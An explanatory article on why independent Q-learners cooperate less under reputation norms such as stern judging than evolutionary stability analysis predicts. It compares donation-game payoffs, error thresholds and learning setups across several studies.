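# Why reinforcement learners cooperate less than evolutionary stability analysis predicts when benefits far exceed costs

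## What are the game, the reputations and the learners?

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. When a person helps a stranger, others hear of it, and a third party becomes more willing to help the helper later. Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of which behaviours spread when the more successful ones multiply. It has identified rules for awarding reputations under which such cooperation, once established, holds out against players who never help. Independent reinforcement learners, programs that each adjust their own behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward, often fail to reach this cooperation. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) placed ten learners under one of the best of these rules, with help worth five times its cost. The learners cooperated barely more than under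 a rule that made reputations meaningless. A model of players who copy one another predicts 70 to 75% cooperation in the same situation.

### The donation game

Two players meet, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor either cooperates, giving the recipient a benefit b at a cost c to itself, or defects, which leaves both players' payoffs unchanged. Because b is larger than c, a population in which every donor cooperates is better off than one in which every donor defects. In a single meeting, though, the donor gets nothing back, so defecting is the better choice. Researchers usually set c to 1, so the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, equals b.

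Anastassacos and colleagues use the two-sided form, in which each player is both donor and recipient. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 0. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 5. At a ratio of 10, these payoffs are 9, 0, −1 and 10.

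In each of these comparisons, a player gets exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Defecting yields 5 rather than 4, or 10 rather than 9, when the partner cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 when the partner defects. Doubling the benefit makes mutual cooperation far more valuable without changing the immediate gain from defecting. A higher benefit-to-cost ratio can therefore favour cooperation only through reputation, which lets a player's actions affect how others treat that player later.

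Other work on the same question separates the roles of donor and recipient. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) uses a one-sided game in which a donor either loses c or breaks even and a recipient either gains b or gets nothing, so a player's costs and benefits come in different encounters. Smit and Santos expect this delay to make learning slightly less consistent. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) lets the donor give any amount from nothing to the full donation. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses b differently, for the strength of the temptation to defect, and its standard value of b, 0.1, corresponds to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 11.

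### Reputations, action rules and social norms

In the basic model, partners meet at random, and each player carries a public label, good or bad, that everyone sees. Smit and Santos mention that this could come about through gossip over an efficient network or through a central judge who watches encounters and broadcasts the verdict. When opinions are private, people can disagree about who deserves help. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) describes the known result that refusals then begin to look unjustified, reputations decay, and cooperation may collapse. Public labels remove these disagreements, which makes the learners' failure more surprising.

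An action rule specifies whether a player cooperates or defects, given the player's own reputation and the partner's. Each reputation is either good or bad, so there are four combinations, and choosing one of two actions for each gives sixteen possible rules. The discriminator cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. An unconditional defector always defects, and an unconditional cooperator always cooperates. Another rule reverses the discriminator, cooperating with bad partners and defecting against good ones. It seems perverse only because the labels are called "good" and "bad". Anastassacos and colleagues label their agents 0 and 1 and attach no meaning to either number in advance.

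A social norm here is the rule that gives a donor a new reputation after an observed action. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for the assessment rule and the action rule together. A first-order norm depends only on the donor's action, a second-order norm adds the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm also adds the donor's previous reputation. The table shows the donor's new reputation under four norms common in this literature.

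| Donor's action | Recipient's reputation | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Cooperates | Bad | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Defects | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Defects | Bad | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

All four norms reward helping a good recipient and penalise refusing one, but they differ in how they judge actions towards bad recipients. Under image scoring, the only first-order norm in the table, a discriminator that refuses to help a known defector gets a bad reputation, and the next discriminator it meets will refuse to help it. Simple standing and stern judging treat the refusal as justified. Under shunning, a donor gets a bad reputation whether it helps a bad recipient or refuses, so a player with a bad reputation can't repair it until it meets a good recipient.

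Stern judging differs from simple standing in one case, because it labels a donor bad for helping a bad recipient. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named the norm in *Stern-Judging* after it emerged from their model of selection among norms. Under stern judging, an unconditional cooperator loses its good label whenever it helps a bad recipient. Barring errors, a discriminator earns a good label in every encounter, and a bad player who starts to act as a discriminator regains a good label after one turn as donor. Anastassacos and colleagues use stern judging as their main test case and compare it with a norm that labels everyone bad whatever they do, so that the label carries no information.

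### Mistakes in acting and in judging

The models include two kinds of error that real players make. An execution error occurs when a player who means to cooperate defects instead, for example because they lack the resources. Players who mean to defect always do so. An assessment error occurs when the observer assigns the opposite of the label that the norm prescribes. Smit and Santos set both error rates at 1%, and Kawakatsu and colleagues set them at 2%. Anastassacos and colleagues use an assessment error rate of 0.1%, which is enough to make the effect of the starting reputations fade over a long run.

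Suppose a player intends to help a good recipient and both error rates are 2%. The player gets a good label if both steps go right, or if both go wrong and the mistakes cancel. The probability of a good label is therefore 0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.02, or about 96%. The other 4% of these encounters produce a bad label. Even a population made up entirely of discriminators always contains a few bad reputations, so the rows of the table for bad recipients stay in use.

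### How a Q-learner updates its estimates

Q-learning is a method for learning from experience how much each action is worth in each situation. In its tabular form, an agent stores a number, Q(s, a), for each pair of a state s (what the agent observes) and an action a. This number estimates the total reward the agent will receive if it takes action a in state s and its best-rated actions from then on, with later rewards counting for less.

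In Anastassacos and colleagues' model, an agent's state is its current partner's reputation, its actions are to cooperate or defect, and its reward is the payoff from the game. The agent therefore learns four numbers, one for each combination of reputation and action. Because the state leaves out the agent's own reputation, these numbers can express only four of the sixteen action rules: the discriminator, its mirror image and the two unconditional rules. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the agent's own reputation, so its agents can respond to both reputations.

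An agent corrects its table one experience at a time. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard update, here with α for the learning rate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here, r is the reward just received, and s′ is the next state, which is the reputation of the next partner. The "max" term is the highest estimate currently in the table for s′. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which combines the reward just received with an estimate of future rewards.

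The learning rate α sets how much of the gap the agent closes at each step. Anastassacos and colleagues use 0.01, so an agent needs about 69 updates to get halfway to a fixed target. Smit and Santos use 0.1 in their experiments, which reduces this to about seven. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on reward one step later. At 0.99, the value in the 2021 experiments, a reward a hundred rounds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. At 0.9, which Ku and colleagues use, a reward ten rounds away counts for about 35%.

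Over repeated episodes, a reward also raises the table entries for earlier steps, with discounting reducing the amount at each step back. In one of the survey's examples, an agent walks along a row of three cells and finds a reward of 1 beyond the last. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, the entry for the last cell rises to 1 in the first episode, the middle cell's to 0.9 in the second, and the first cell's to 0.81 in the third. The agent can learn that the first step is worthwhile only because each cell leads recognisably to the next.

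An agent that always took its best-rated action would never discover that another had become better. Q-learners therefore pick an action at random with a small probability, called the exploration rate. Anastassacos and colleagues hold this rate at 0.1 throughout. With two actions, half of the random picks match the preferred one, so an agent departs from its preference in about 5% of rounds. Unlike an execution error, exploration can make a habitual defector cooperate as well as make a cooperator defect.

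As an example of a single update with the settings from 2021 (α = 0.01, γ = 0.99, b = 5, c = 1), suppose an agent meets a good partner, and its table holds 10 for cooperating with good partners and 12 for defecting against them. It would normally defect, but this time it explores and cooperates. The partner also cooperates, so the reward is 4. The next partner is good too, and the highest estimate for that state is 12. The fresh estimate is therefore 4 + 0.99 × 12 = 15.88, which is 5.88 above the current entry for cooperation. The agent raises that entry by a hundredth of the gap, from 10 to 10.0588. If the partner had defected, the reward would have been −1 and the entry would have risen only to 10.0088. If the agent had defected while the partner cooperated, the fresh estimate would have been 16.88, which is higher by 1 because the agent would have avoided the cost of cooperating.

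Smit and Santos change the formula to suit their one-sided game. Their update has no discount factor and no estimate of the next state. When a donor cooperates, it immediately assigns the cost to that action. When an agent later receives a donation, or is refused one, it assigns the result to its most recent action as a donor. This shortcut connects a benefit with an earlier good deed, but the connection can be wrong because the donor may be responding to a reputation formed in some other way.

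According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the estimates in tabular Q-learning are guaranteed to converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate declines suitably. The guarantee also assumes that the environment responds with fixed probabilities. Independent Q-learning breaks that condition because each agent treats the others as part of its environment while they are revising their own tables, so the guarantee does not cover what a population of such agents settles into. Anastassacos and colleagues discard each agent's stored experiences after every episode, so that it does not learn from partners who have since changed, and they keep the learning and exploration rates constant.

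### Copying the successful and learning from one's own rewards

Evolutionary models usually work by social learning, in which a player compares its payoff with another player's and tends to copy the other's whole action rule if that rule has earned more. In the simulations of Kawakatsu and colleagues, 50 players go through 2,500 rounds, long enough for reputations to settle, before randomly chosen pairs compare payoffs. An independent Q-learner observes only its own reward and uses it to update its estimate for the one action it took in the one state it was in. It comes to behave as a discriminator only if its separate estimates for good and bad partners favour cooperating with the good and defecting against the bad. Geng and colleagues point out that similar equations can describe both processes, applied to strategies in a population for social learning and to actions within an individual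 for Q-learning. But the two processes can produce opposite outcomes. In network models without reputations, the best-connected players typically sustain cooperation when players learn by imitation, but Ku and colleagues found that Q-learners in the same positions hardly cooperate.

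## What does stability analysis predict as the benefit-to-cost ratio rises?

To test whether an action rule is evolutionarily stable, a modeller starts with a population in which everyone uses it and adds a few mutants, players who use a different rule. The rule is stable if every possible kind of mutant earns less than the established players, so that mutants would die out as players copy higher earners. Smit and Santos, as well as Glynatsi and colleagues, assume a population so large that a few mutants don't affect anyone else's payoff, and let reputations settle before comparing earnings. Mutants differ only in how they act, and there are too few of them to change the norm by which the population judges them.

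### The invasion test for discriminators

In our example, a population of discriminators plays the one-sided donation game under stern judging, with b = 5 and c = 1. We assume for now that nobody makes mistakes, so every discriminator has a good label and every donor cooperates. A player who acts once as donor and once as recipient loses 1 and receives 5, a net gain of b − c = 4.

An unconditional defector who enters this population avoids the cost of helping. After its first refusal it is labeled bad, and discriminators refuse to help it from then on. It could regain a good label by refusing a bad recipient, but it meets none. Its long-run gain is therefore 0, and discriminators do better whenever b is larger than c.

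An unconditional cooperator is harder to keep out. With no bad recipients around, it behaves just like a discriminator, so it also earns 4. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) shows why such a tie is dangerous in a game where the same two players meet repeatedly. There, players who copy their partner's last move earn as much as unconditional cooperators. Chance alone can then make unconditional cooperators common enough for defectors to exploit.

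Labeling errors break the tie between unconditional cooperators and discriminators. If observers assign the wrong label 2% of the time, about 2% of discriminators have a bad label at any moment. An unconditional cooperator still helps these players, so it bears a cost that a discriminator would have avoided, and stern judging then gives it a bad label. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) identify this penalty for helping bad players as the feature that lets observers distinguish unconditional cooperators from discriminators.

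The next table applies the payoff formulas of Glynatsi and colleagues to the example, with 2% assessment errors and no execution errors. Each gain covers one turn as donor and one as recipient.

| Player in a population of discriminators | Time with a good label | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | 98.0% | 3.92 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 96.1% | 3.80 |
| Unconditional defector | 3.9% | 0.20 |
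| Mirror image of the discriminator | 2.0% | 0.08 |

Discriminators beat all three rivals. They lead the defector by 3.72 but the unconditional cooperator by only 0.12, and that second lead shrinks to zero as errors become rarer. Under simple standing, which doesn't penalise helping a bad recipient, the lead over the unconditional cooperator would be 0.02, the cost of the cooperator's donations to bad recipients. Without mistakes, a mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators contains no bad labels, so the two earn the same payoff. *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) found that mistakes raise cooperation under simple standing for this reason.

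### The leading eight

In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa applied this kind of test to a class of norms that included third-order norms, which depend on both players' reputations and the donor's action. Each third-order norm consists of eight verdicts, so there are 256 possible norms and, with sixteen action rules for each, 4,096 combinations. Ohtsuki and Iwasa found eight norms, now called the leading eight, that with a suitable action rule resist every mutant and keep cooperation close to 100% when errors are rare.

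Fujimoto and Ohtsuki restate what the eight have in common:

- A good donor who helps a good recipient stays good.
- Any donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.
- A bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good again.

These requirements settle five of the eight verdicts. The other three concern a good donor who helps a bad recipient and a bad donor who helps or refuses one. Each of these can go either way, so eight norms meet the requirements. Stern judging and simple standing are the only two of these norms that ignore the donor's previous reputation. Image scoring and shunning fail because they penalise a good donor for refusing a bad recipient.

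When errors are very rare, all eight norms are stable whenever b is greater than c, which is true of every donation game. Glynatsi and colleagues recover another sixteen norms, already known from earlier work, that are stable only if b is more than twice c. Under these norms, a bad donor regains a good reputation by refusing to donate to a good recipient, and so saves the cost of one donation. This reduces the advantage of a good reputation from b to b − c, which must exceed c for the norm to be stable.

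In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Glaubitz and Fu (2024) let an encounter change the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's, which raises the threshold in another way. Under some of the norms they study, a bad recipient becomes good as soon as a good donor refuses to help it. Let q be the share of reputation updates that concern donors. An unconditional defector is then labelled good a fraction 1 − q of the time and earns (1 − q)b. The cooperative residents earn b − c, which is more only if b/c exceeds 1/q. If half of the updates concern recipients, the threshold is 2. Neither complication arises under ordinary stern judging, the norm that Anastassacos and colleagues gave their learners.

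### The exact threshold when players make mistakes

Earlier conditions for stable cooperation assumed that errors were vanishingly rare and that nearly everyone was good. Glynatsi and colleagues removed both assumptions. Their method turns on one quantity, Δv, the amount by which a player who is good now will out-earn a player who is bad now over the whole future. An action rule that prescribes cooperation in some situation is stable there only if

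$$\big[\tilde R(C)-\tilde R(D)\big]\,\Delta v > c$$

R̃(C) is the probability that the donor gets a good label after cooperating in that situation, including the effect of assessment errors, and R̃(D) is the same probability after defecting. The left-hand side is the increase in the donor's future earnings from the effect of cooperating on its reputation, and the right-hand side is the immediate cost of cooperating. Where the rule prescribes defection, the inequality is reversed. A rule is evolutionarily stable if and only if the relevant inequality holds for all four combinations of donor and recipient reputation.

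For discriminators under stern judging, Δv equals b. A donor's new label doesn't depend on its previous one, so a label lasts only until its holder next acts as donor. Players are equally likely to be donor or recipient in each game, so on average a player is recipient once before next acting as donor. A recipient with a good label receives a donation worth b, instead of the nothing it would receive with a bad label.

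With an assessment error rate μ, a donor gets a good label with probability 1 − μ after helping a good recipient and μ after refusing one. Helping therefore raises the chance of a good label by 1 − 2μ, so cooperating with good recipients is the better choice if (1 − 2μ)b > c. Helping a bad recipient lowers that chance by 1 − 2μ, so refusing is better at any b, as long as observers are right more often than wrong.

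Glynatsi and colleagues also include execution errors, with probability μₑ, and a third kind of mistake, in which an observer takes a defection for cooperation, with probability ε. The full condition for stern judging is

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{(1-2\mu)(1-\mu_e)(1-\varepsilon)}$$

The critical ratio is 1.03 when assessment and execution errors both occur 1% of the time, as in Smit and Santos's experiments, and 1.06 when both occur 2% of the time. With the 0.1% assessment errors in Anastassacos and colleagues' model, it is 1.002. Assessment errors alone would raise it to 5 only if observers assigned the wrong label 40% of the time, close to the 50% error rate of random labels. The learning experiments used ratios of 5 and 10, at which cooperation under stern judging is well within the stable range.

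Simple standing has the same threshold. Stern judging usually does best among the leading eight in evolutionary simulations, but Glynatsi and colleagues conclude from the shared threshold that the size of its stable region can't be the reason. They suggest that mutants lose more under stern judging. The gap between residents and mutants, averaged over all fifteen alternative action rules, was larger under stern judging than under simple standing, both when cooperation cost a fifth of the benefit and when it cost three fifths.

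### Why the prediction is a step

Once b/c has passed the threshold, raising it further doesn't change how much a stable population cooperates. The level of cooperation depends on which action rule people use, how many of them have good labels and how often they make mistakes, none of which depends on b or c. Under stern judging with both error rates at 1%, the threshold is 1.03, and discriminators fail the stability test below it. Above it, about 98% of discriminators have a good label and donors cooperate in about 97% of encounters, whether the ratio is 1.25, 5 or 10.

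Smit and Santos confirmed this on a larger scale. Their model divides the population into a majority and a minority group, and they tested all 65,536 combinations of a norm with an action rule for each group. As they varied the majority's benefit and error rate, the number of stable combinations stayed constant over wide regions and changed abruptly at the borders. The largest region covered benefit-to-cost ratios from 1.2 to 10 and error rates from almost zero to 43%. When they lowered the ratio from 5 to 1.25, close to the edge, cooperation in the stable combinations stayed exactly the same. Fairness, the ratio of the worse-off group's payoff to the better-off group's, changed in some of them because payoffs depend on the benefit even when behaviour doesn't.

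How far cooperation rises at the critical ratio depends on the norm. Discriminators are stable above the same critical ratio under shunning as under stern judging. But under shunning, donors also get a bad label for refusing to help someone with a bad label, so with 1% errors only about a third of the population has a good label, and donors cooperate in about a third of encounters. Glynatsi and colleagues make the general point that stable norms can support any level of cooperation, so a norm that passes the stability test doesn't necessarily produce much cooperation.

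A higher ratio increases the margin by which mutants lose. In the example with 2% assessment errors, a discriminator out-earns an unconditional defector by 0.20 at a ratio of 1.25, by 3.72 at 5 and by 8.43 at 10. The stability test checks only whether this margin is positive. Anyone who expects learners to cooperate more as b/c rises is relying on the margin's size, which the test doesn't take into account.

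All these predictions assume public labels. When each observer keeps a private opinion, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find that unconditional defectors always invade under stern judging, because disagreements accumulate until observers can't tell residents from defectors. Four other members of the leading eight, including simple standing, resist both unconditional defectors and unconditional cooperators only while b/c is between 1 and 2, assuming very rare assessment errors and no errors in acting. Above 2, unconditional cooperators invade. A discriminator sometimes refuses to help someone whom only it considers bad, and everyone else then thinks worse of the discriminator. Unconditional cooperators avoid this risk, and their better reputation is worth more as b grows. The learners in the 2021 experiments saw public labels, so this loss of stability at high b/c can't explain their defection.

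### What imitators do in a population of ten

Anastassacos and colleagues compare their learners with a forecast of 70 to 75% cooperation. They take it from Santos and colleagues' study of populations of 5 to 130 players, not from a stability test. In populations this small, chance can spread a lower-earning rule to everyone or eliminate a stable one.

Santos and colleagues allow the same four action rules that Anastassacos and colleagues' learners can express. A player copies another player's rule with probability

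$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta f}}$$

where Δf is the other player's lead in payoff and β sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. At their value of β, which is 1, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of being copied and a lead of 4 gives 98%. A player who is behind by 1 still has a 27% chance.

The researchers assume that new rules appear so rarely that one contest between rules ends before the next begins. The population therefore nearly always follows a single rule, occasionally switching to another. From the probability of each switch, they calculate the share of time the population spends under each of the four rules, and from this the average share of encounters in which donors help. The results also held over a wide range of mutation rates in simulations where all four rules could be present together.

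With b = 5 and c = 1, stern judging produced the most cooperation at every population size. A population of 50 spent about half its time as discriminators and half using the mirror-image rule, which swaps the meanings of the two labels and produces just as much cooperation under this norm. Simple standing did worse in small populations because they often switched from unconditional cooperation, or from the mirror-image rule, to universal defection. The stability test does not predict this difference because the two norms have the same threshold.

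Santos and colleagues plot the result for ten players on a curve without giving a number. Anastassacos and colleagues cite it first as "as much as 75%" and a few paragraphs later as "as much as 70%". Both figures are probably readings of the same point on the curve, so the comparison can't be more precise than a range of 70 to 75%.

The range also reflects errors built into the model. In Santos and colleagues' model, 8% of intended donations fail, 1% of new labels are wrong, and players misread a partner's label 1% of the time. With these errors, even a large population made up entirely of discriminators would cooperate in only about 82% of encounters, so errors account for much of the gap between 75% and full cooperation. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners faced far fewer such errors but also explored at random, so the imitation model is only a rough benchmark for them.

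This forecast also depends on b/c differently from the stability prediction. Payoffs affect the copying probability, so the forecast changes gradually with the benefit and has no single threshold. It is an average over a long history, so it includes periods when a small population defects.

### Universal defection passes the same test

In a population of unconditional defectors under stern judging, refusing a good recipient earns a bad label and refusing a bad one earns a good label, so about half of the population has a good label at any time. A lone discriminator helps the good half, so it loses c in about half of its turns as donor. It gets nothing in return because the defectors ignore labels. With c = 1, it loses 0.5 per turn as donor on average, while the defectors break even.

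In the notation of Glynatsi and colleagues, Δv is zero here, since a good reputation brings no extra donations. The left-hand side of their condition is then zero in every situation, so defection is the best response for any positive cost, whatever the benefit b. Universal defection is therefore equally stable at benefit-to-cost ratios of 1.1, 10 and 1,000. Smit and Santos call this result trivial. It is mathematically trivial, but it means that raising b/c never removes the bad outcome and only adds a good one once the ratio passes the threshold.

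García and Traulsen point out that a static test of this kind can identify several stable states but doesn't show how a population reaches any of them. In their repeated game with three strategies, reciprocating and defecting populations are both stable, and the starting mixture determines which one emerges. For reputations, we would similarly need to know how many discriminators a population needs before a good label is worth earning. Glynatsi and colleagues' conditions don't give that number, because they cover only a few rare mutants in a population that already follows a single rule. Ten Q-learners that are still filling in their tables have no established rule, so their eventual defection doesn't contradict the finding that cooperation is stable.

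## How much cooperation have learning agents reached?

Cooperation and universal defection are both stable under stern judging, so stability analysis can't predict which one a population of learners will reach. In the 2021 study, ten Q-learners mostly defected at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. But in 2024, fifty learners came close to the predicted level of cooperation at a ratio of 10, and in 2026, a hundred learners moved from defection to discrimination at a ratio of 5. These experiments differ in many settings at once and don't all measure the same thing.

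### Ten learners under stern judging

In the baseline experiment of Anastassacos and colleagues, a central observer applied stern judging throughout, so the agents only had to learn how to act on the labels. Each run had 10,000 episodes of 200 random two-player encounters. The population had ten agents, so each took part in about 400,000 encounters. The researchers varied the benefit but not the learning settings. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds for each setting and compared them with results under the norm that labels everyone bad.

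At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, the learners reached about 40% cooperation. At a ratio of 5, the difference between stern judging and the uninformative norm was negligible. Most agents had settled on defecting regardless of their partner's label.

Cooperation in these results is far below the stability prediction, which is the level of a population of discriminators. It also rises as the benefit-to-cost ratio goes from 5 to 10, although the prediction stays the same.

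A shortage of experience is an unlikely explanation. A habitual defector in a population of defectors, where about half the partners have good labels, still cooperates in 5% of its encounters because of exploration. Over a run, it therefore cooperates with a partner labelled good about 10,000 times. Its estimates move halfway to a fixed target in about 69 updates, so if it learns once from each experience, it can halve the remaining gap about 145 times. Longer training would add little unless the other agents' behaviour changed.

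### What a figure of 40% can mean

Anastassacos and colleagues did not count cooperative acts. They took the average reward in the last half of the episodes, "weighted by b", as the level of cooperation. Each cooperative act adds b − c to the total reward. If players cooperate in a share x of their decisions, the average reward per player in each encounter is x(b − c). Dividing this by b − c would recover x exactly. Dividing it by b gives a lower figure:

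$$\frac{x(b-c)}{b}=x\left(1-\frac{c}{b}\right)$$

On that scale, full cooperation would be 80% at a ratio of 5 and 90% at a ratio of 10. Elsewhere, the researchers describe their measure as a proportion of the maximum payoff from cooperation, which suggests they divided by b − c. The choice of scale makes little difference to the main result, since 40% at a ratio of 10 would mean at most 44% cooperation.

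Exploration also narrows the range of possible results. Habitual defectors cooperate 5% of the time by accident. Discriminators sometimes refuse good partners by accident, which earns them a bad label and leads the next partner to refuse them. With the 2021 settings, about 95% of a population of discriminators would have good labels, and the population would cooperate in about 90% of its decisions. The table gives the readings these two populations would produce.

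| Population, with exploration at 0.1 | Actual cooperation | Reward divided by b, at b/c = 5 | Reward divided by b, at b/c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unconditional defectors | 5% | 4% | 4.5% |
| All discriminators | 90% | 72% | 81% |

So the learners could have matched the imitators' 70 to 75% despite exploring, although dividing by b would have reduced a perfect result at a ratio of 5 to 72%. The comparison with the uninformative norm avoids most of these difficulties because exploration and scaling affect both norms alike. It is the baseline experiment's strongest evidence that the reputations made almost no difference at a ratio of 5.

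The average at a ratio of 10 is harder to interpret because different outcomes can produce similar averages. If everyone learns to discriminate and cooperates 90% of the time in 8 of the 20 runs, and everyone defects except when exploring in the other 12, the average is 39%. It would be nearly the same if every population cooperated about 40% of the time, or if populations split over which label deserves cooperation. For example, five discriminators and five players using the opposite rule would cooperate about 45% of the time, almost entirely with others who use the same rule.

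These cases call for different explanations. If some runs succeed completely and others fail, the learners can cooperate, and we need to explain what determines whether a run succeeds. If every run stalls halfway, something prevents the learners from cooperating fully. Anastassacos and colleagues write that their agents fail to achieve cooperation "reliably", which fits a mixture of successful and failed runs, but the average alone can't establish this.

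### Fifty learners in two groups

Smit and Santos also used a ratio of 10 and an exploration rate of 0.1. They mainly studied fairness between groups, so they divided 50 agents into two groups that differed only in size, a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. A donor could see the recipient's reputation and whether they belonged to the same group, so each agent had to learn eight values rather than four.

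Each run lasted 250,000 interactions, so an agent was the donor about 5,000 times and the recipient about as often. The researchers ran every simulation with 50 seeds. They measured cooperation as the probability that the donor cooperates in a randomly chosen interaction.

A norm in this model can judge encounters within a group differently from encounters between groups. The stability analysis predicted the highest cooperation and fairness under the four norms that apply either stern judging or simple standing to each kind of encounter, and its predictions for the four were practically identical. Smit and Santos made these predictions at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and trained the learners at 10, but the comparison is still reasonable because predicted cooperation is the same at both ratios.

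The agents came near the predicted levels of cooperation and fairness under stern judging and some close variants of it, but they lost cooperation, fairness or both under other norms that stability analysis had ranked just as highly. Smit and Santos conclude that independent learners need a strict norm. Their result also shows that, with the same payoffs and learning method, a shortfall can appear under one stable norm and almost disappear under another.

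How close the learners came to the predicted level of cooperation depends partly on how exploration is counted. The prediction of 97% for discriminators does not include exploration. With an exploration rate of 0.1, even a population of only discriminators would cooperate in about 88% of interactions. A population that had learned the best rule perfectly could therefore still fall a little below the prediction.

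Smit and Santos also examined the 50 runs one by one, reading each agent's action rule from its highest estimates. Under stern judging, most populations settled on the discriminator or its mirror image, either of which yields high cooperation if everyone uses it. When stern judging applied within groups and simple standing between them, the runs split about equally among three kinds of outcome, so the average for that norm describes none of them. This is direct evidence that learners under a stable norm can reach very different outcomes in different runs.

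Average cooperation can also hide differences between groups. In a short companion paper, *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) started the agents from random estimates and tested stern judging within groups combined with image scoring between them. Stability analysis allows high cooperation under this combination. The learners sometimes reached it, but they often settled into a state in which only the majority benefited. About 81% of random encounters in this population pair two members of the majority, so average cooperation could be close to 80% while minority members received almost nothing.

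*Learning Fair Cooperation in Systems of Indirect Reciprocity*, a 2023 workshop paper by Smit and Santos, describes an earlier version of the experiment with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 8. The experiment ran for 5,000 episodes of 2,500 interactions with a learning rate of 0.01, the same as in the 2021 study. The agents learned to cooperate under stern judging, simple standing and, more slowly, shunning, but not under image scoring. Their initial value estimates were around 8, well above the 3.5 that full cooperation would yield under the paper's update rule.

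The graphs in the workshop paper show that agents under shunning learned the discriminator's rule, but under shunning that rule leads to cooperation in only about a third of encounters. The graphs plot how likely an agent is to cooperate with a good recipient and with a bad one, so agents that have learned to help good recipients score highly even if few recipients are good.

Smit and Santos also found that at lower benefit-to-cost ratios, cooperation under stern judging became less likely and depended heavily on the agents' starting estimates. So, like the 2021 learners, theirs respond to the size of the benefit even when it is well above the stability threshold.

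### A hundred learners starting from defection

Geng and colleagues ran the largest of the three experiments, with 100 learners and a ratio of 5. They set the starting estimates so that every agent preferred to defect in every situation. The discount factor was 0.999 and the learning rate 0.1. Each agent collected 64 experiences before updating its table and averaged the corrections for each entry. The exploration rate began at 1, so agents first acted entirely at random, and fell to 0.01 over the run.

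Averaged over 100 runs, the agents' preferred rules changed from unconditional defection to discrimination at the same benefit-to-cost ratio at which stern judging made almost no difference in 2021. However, this experiment used image scoring as its norm, and the researchers made every agent defect against partners it saw as bad. The agents learned only whether to cooperate with partners they saw as good.

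That restriction rules out both the unconditional cooperator and the mirror-image rule, so agents can't disagree over which label to reward. It also protects discrimination from the usual weakness of image scoring, which penalises donors for refusing bad recipients. If earning a good label makes it worthwhile to help good recipients, it also makes it worthwhile to help bad ones, so agents with a free choice would have an incentive to stop discriminating.

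The experiment also relied on imperfect information. Agents saw a partner's reputation 90% of the time and otherwise assumed the partner was good. With exploration at its final level, a population of discriminators would then cooperate in about 95% of decisions. With perfect information, the same population would gradually stop cooperating as refusals and bad labels spread from player to player. Assuming that unknown partners are good gives players with bad labels a way back into cooperation.

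The paper's supplement has simulations closer to the 2021 experiment, covering all the leading eight norms, including stern judging and simple standing. Agents that began as unconditional defectors could reach each norm's cooperative rule. The graphs show the shares of that rule and of unconditional defection over time, but not the percentage of encounters in which agents cooperated, so they can't be compared directly with the 40% from 2021. Still, they show that Q-learners can leave universal defection under stern judging without any fixed cooperators.

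### How the three setups differ

The table compares the main learning experiments. For Geng and colleagues, it describes the image-scoring run in the main paper.

| Setting | Anastassacos and colleagues | Smit and Santos | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game form | Two-sided | One-sided | Two-sided |
| Population | 10 | 50, in groups of 45 and 5 | 100 |
| Benefit-to-cost ratio | 5 and 10, among others | 10 | 5 |
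| Norm | Stern judging | Stern judging and others | Image scoring, with defection against bad partners fixed |
| What the agent observes | Partner's reputation | Recipient's reputation and whether they share a group | Own reputation and, 90% of the time, the partner's |
| How reward is credited | Whole payoff goes to the current action, plus an estimate of future reward | Cost goes to the current action, later benefit to the last action as donor | Whole payoff goes to the current action, plus an estimate of future reward |
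| Discount factor | 0.99 | None | 0.999 |
| Exploration rate | 0.1 throughout | 0.1 throughout | Falls from 1 to 0.01 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Starting values | Not reported | Random | Defection preferred everywhere |
| Main measure | Average reward | Share of interactions with cooperation | Share of agents using each rule |

The most useful comparison is between the 2021 and 2024 studies at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10. Both used stern judging and a constant exploration rate of 0.1, yet one reached about 40% cooperation and the other came close to the predicted level. The norm, the payoffs or the exploration rate alone cannot explain the difference. Other possible explanations include population size, the learning rate, what agents observe and how they credit delayed rewards.

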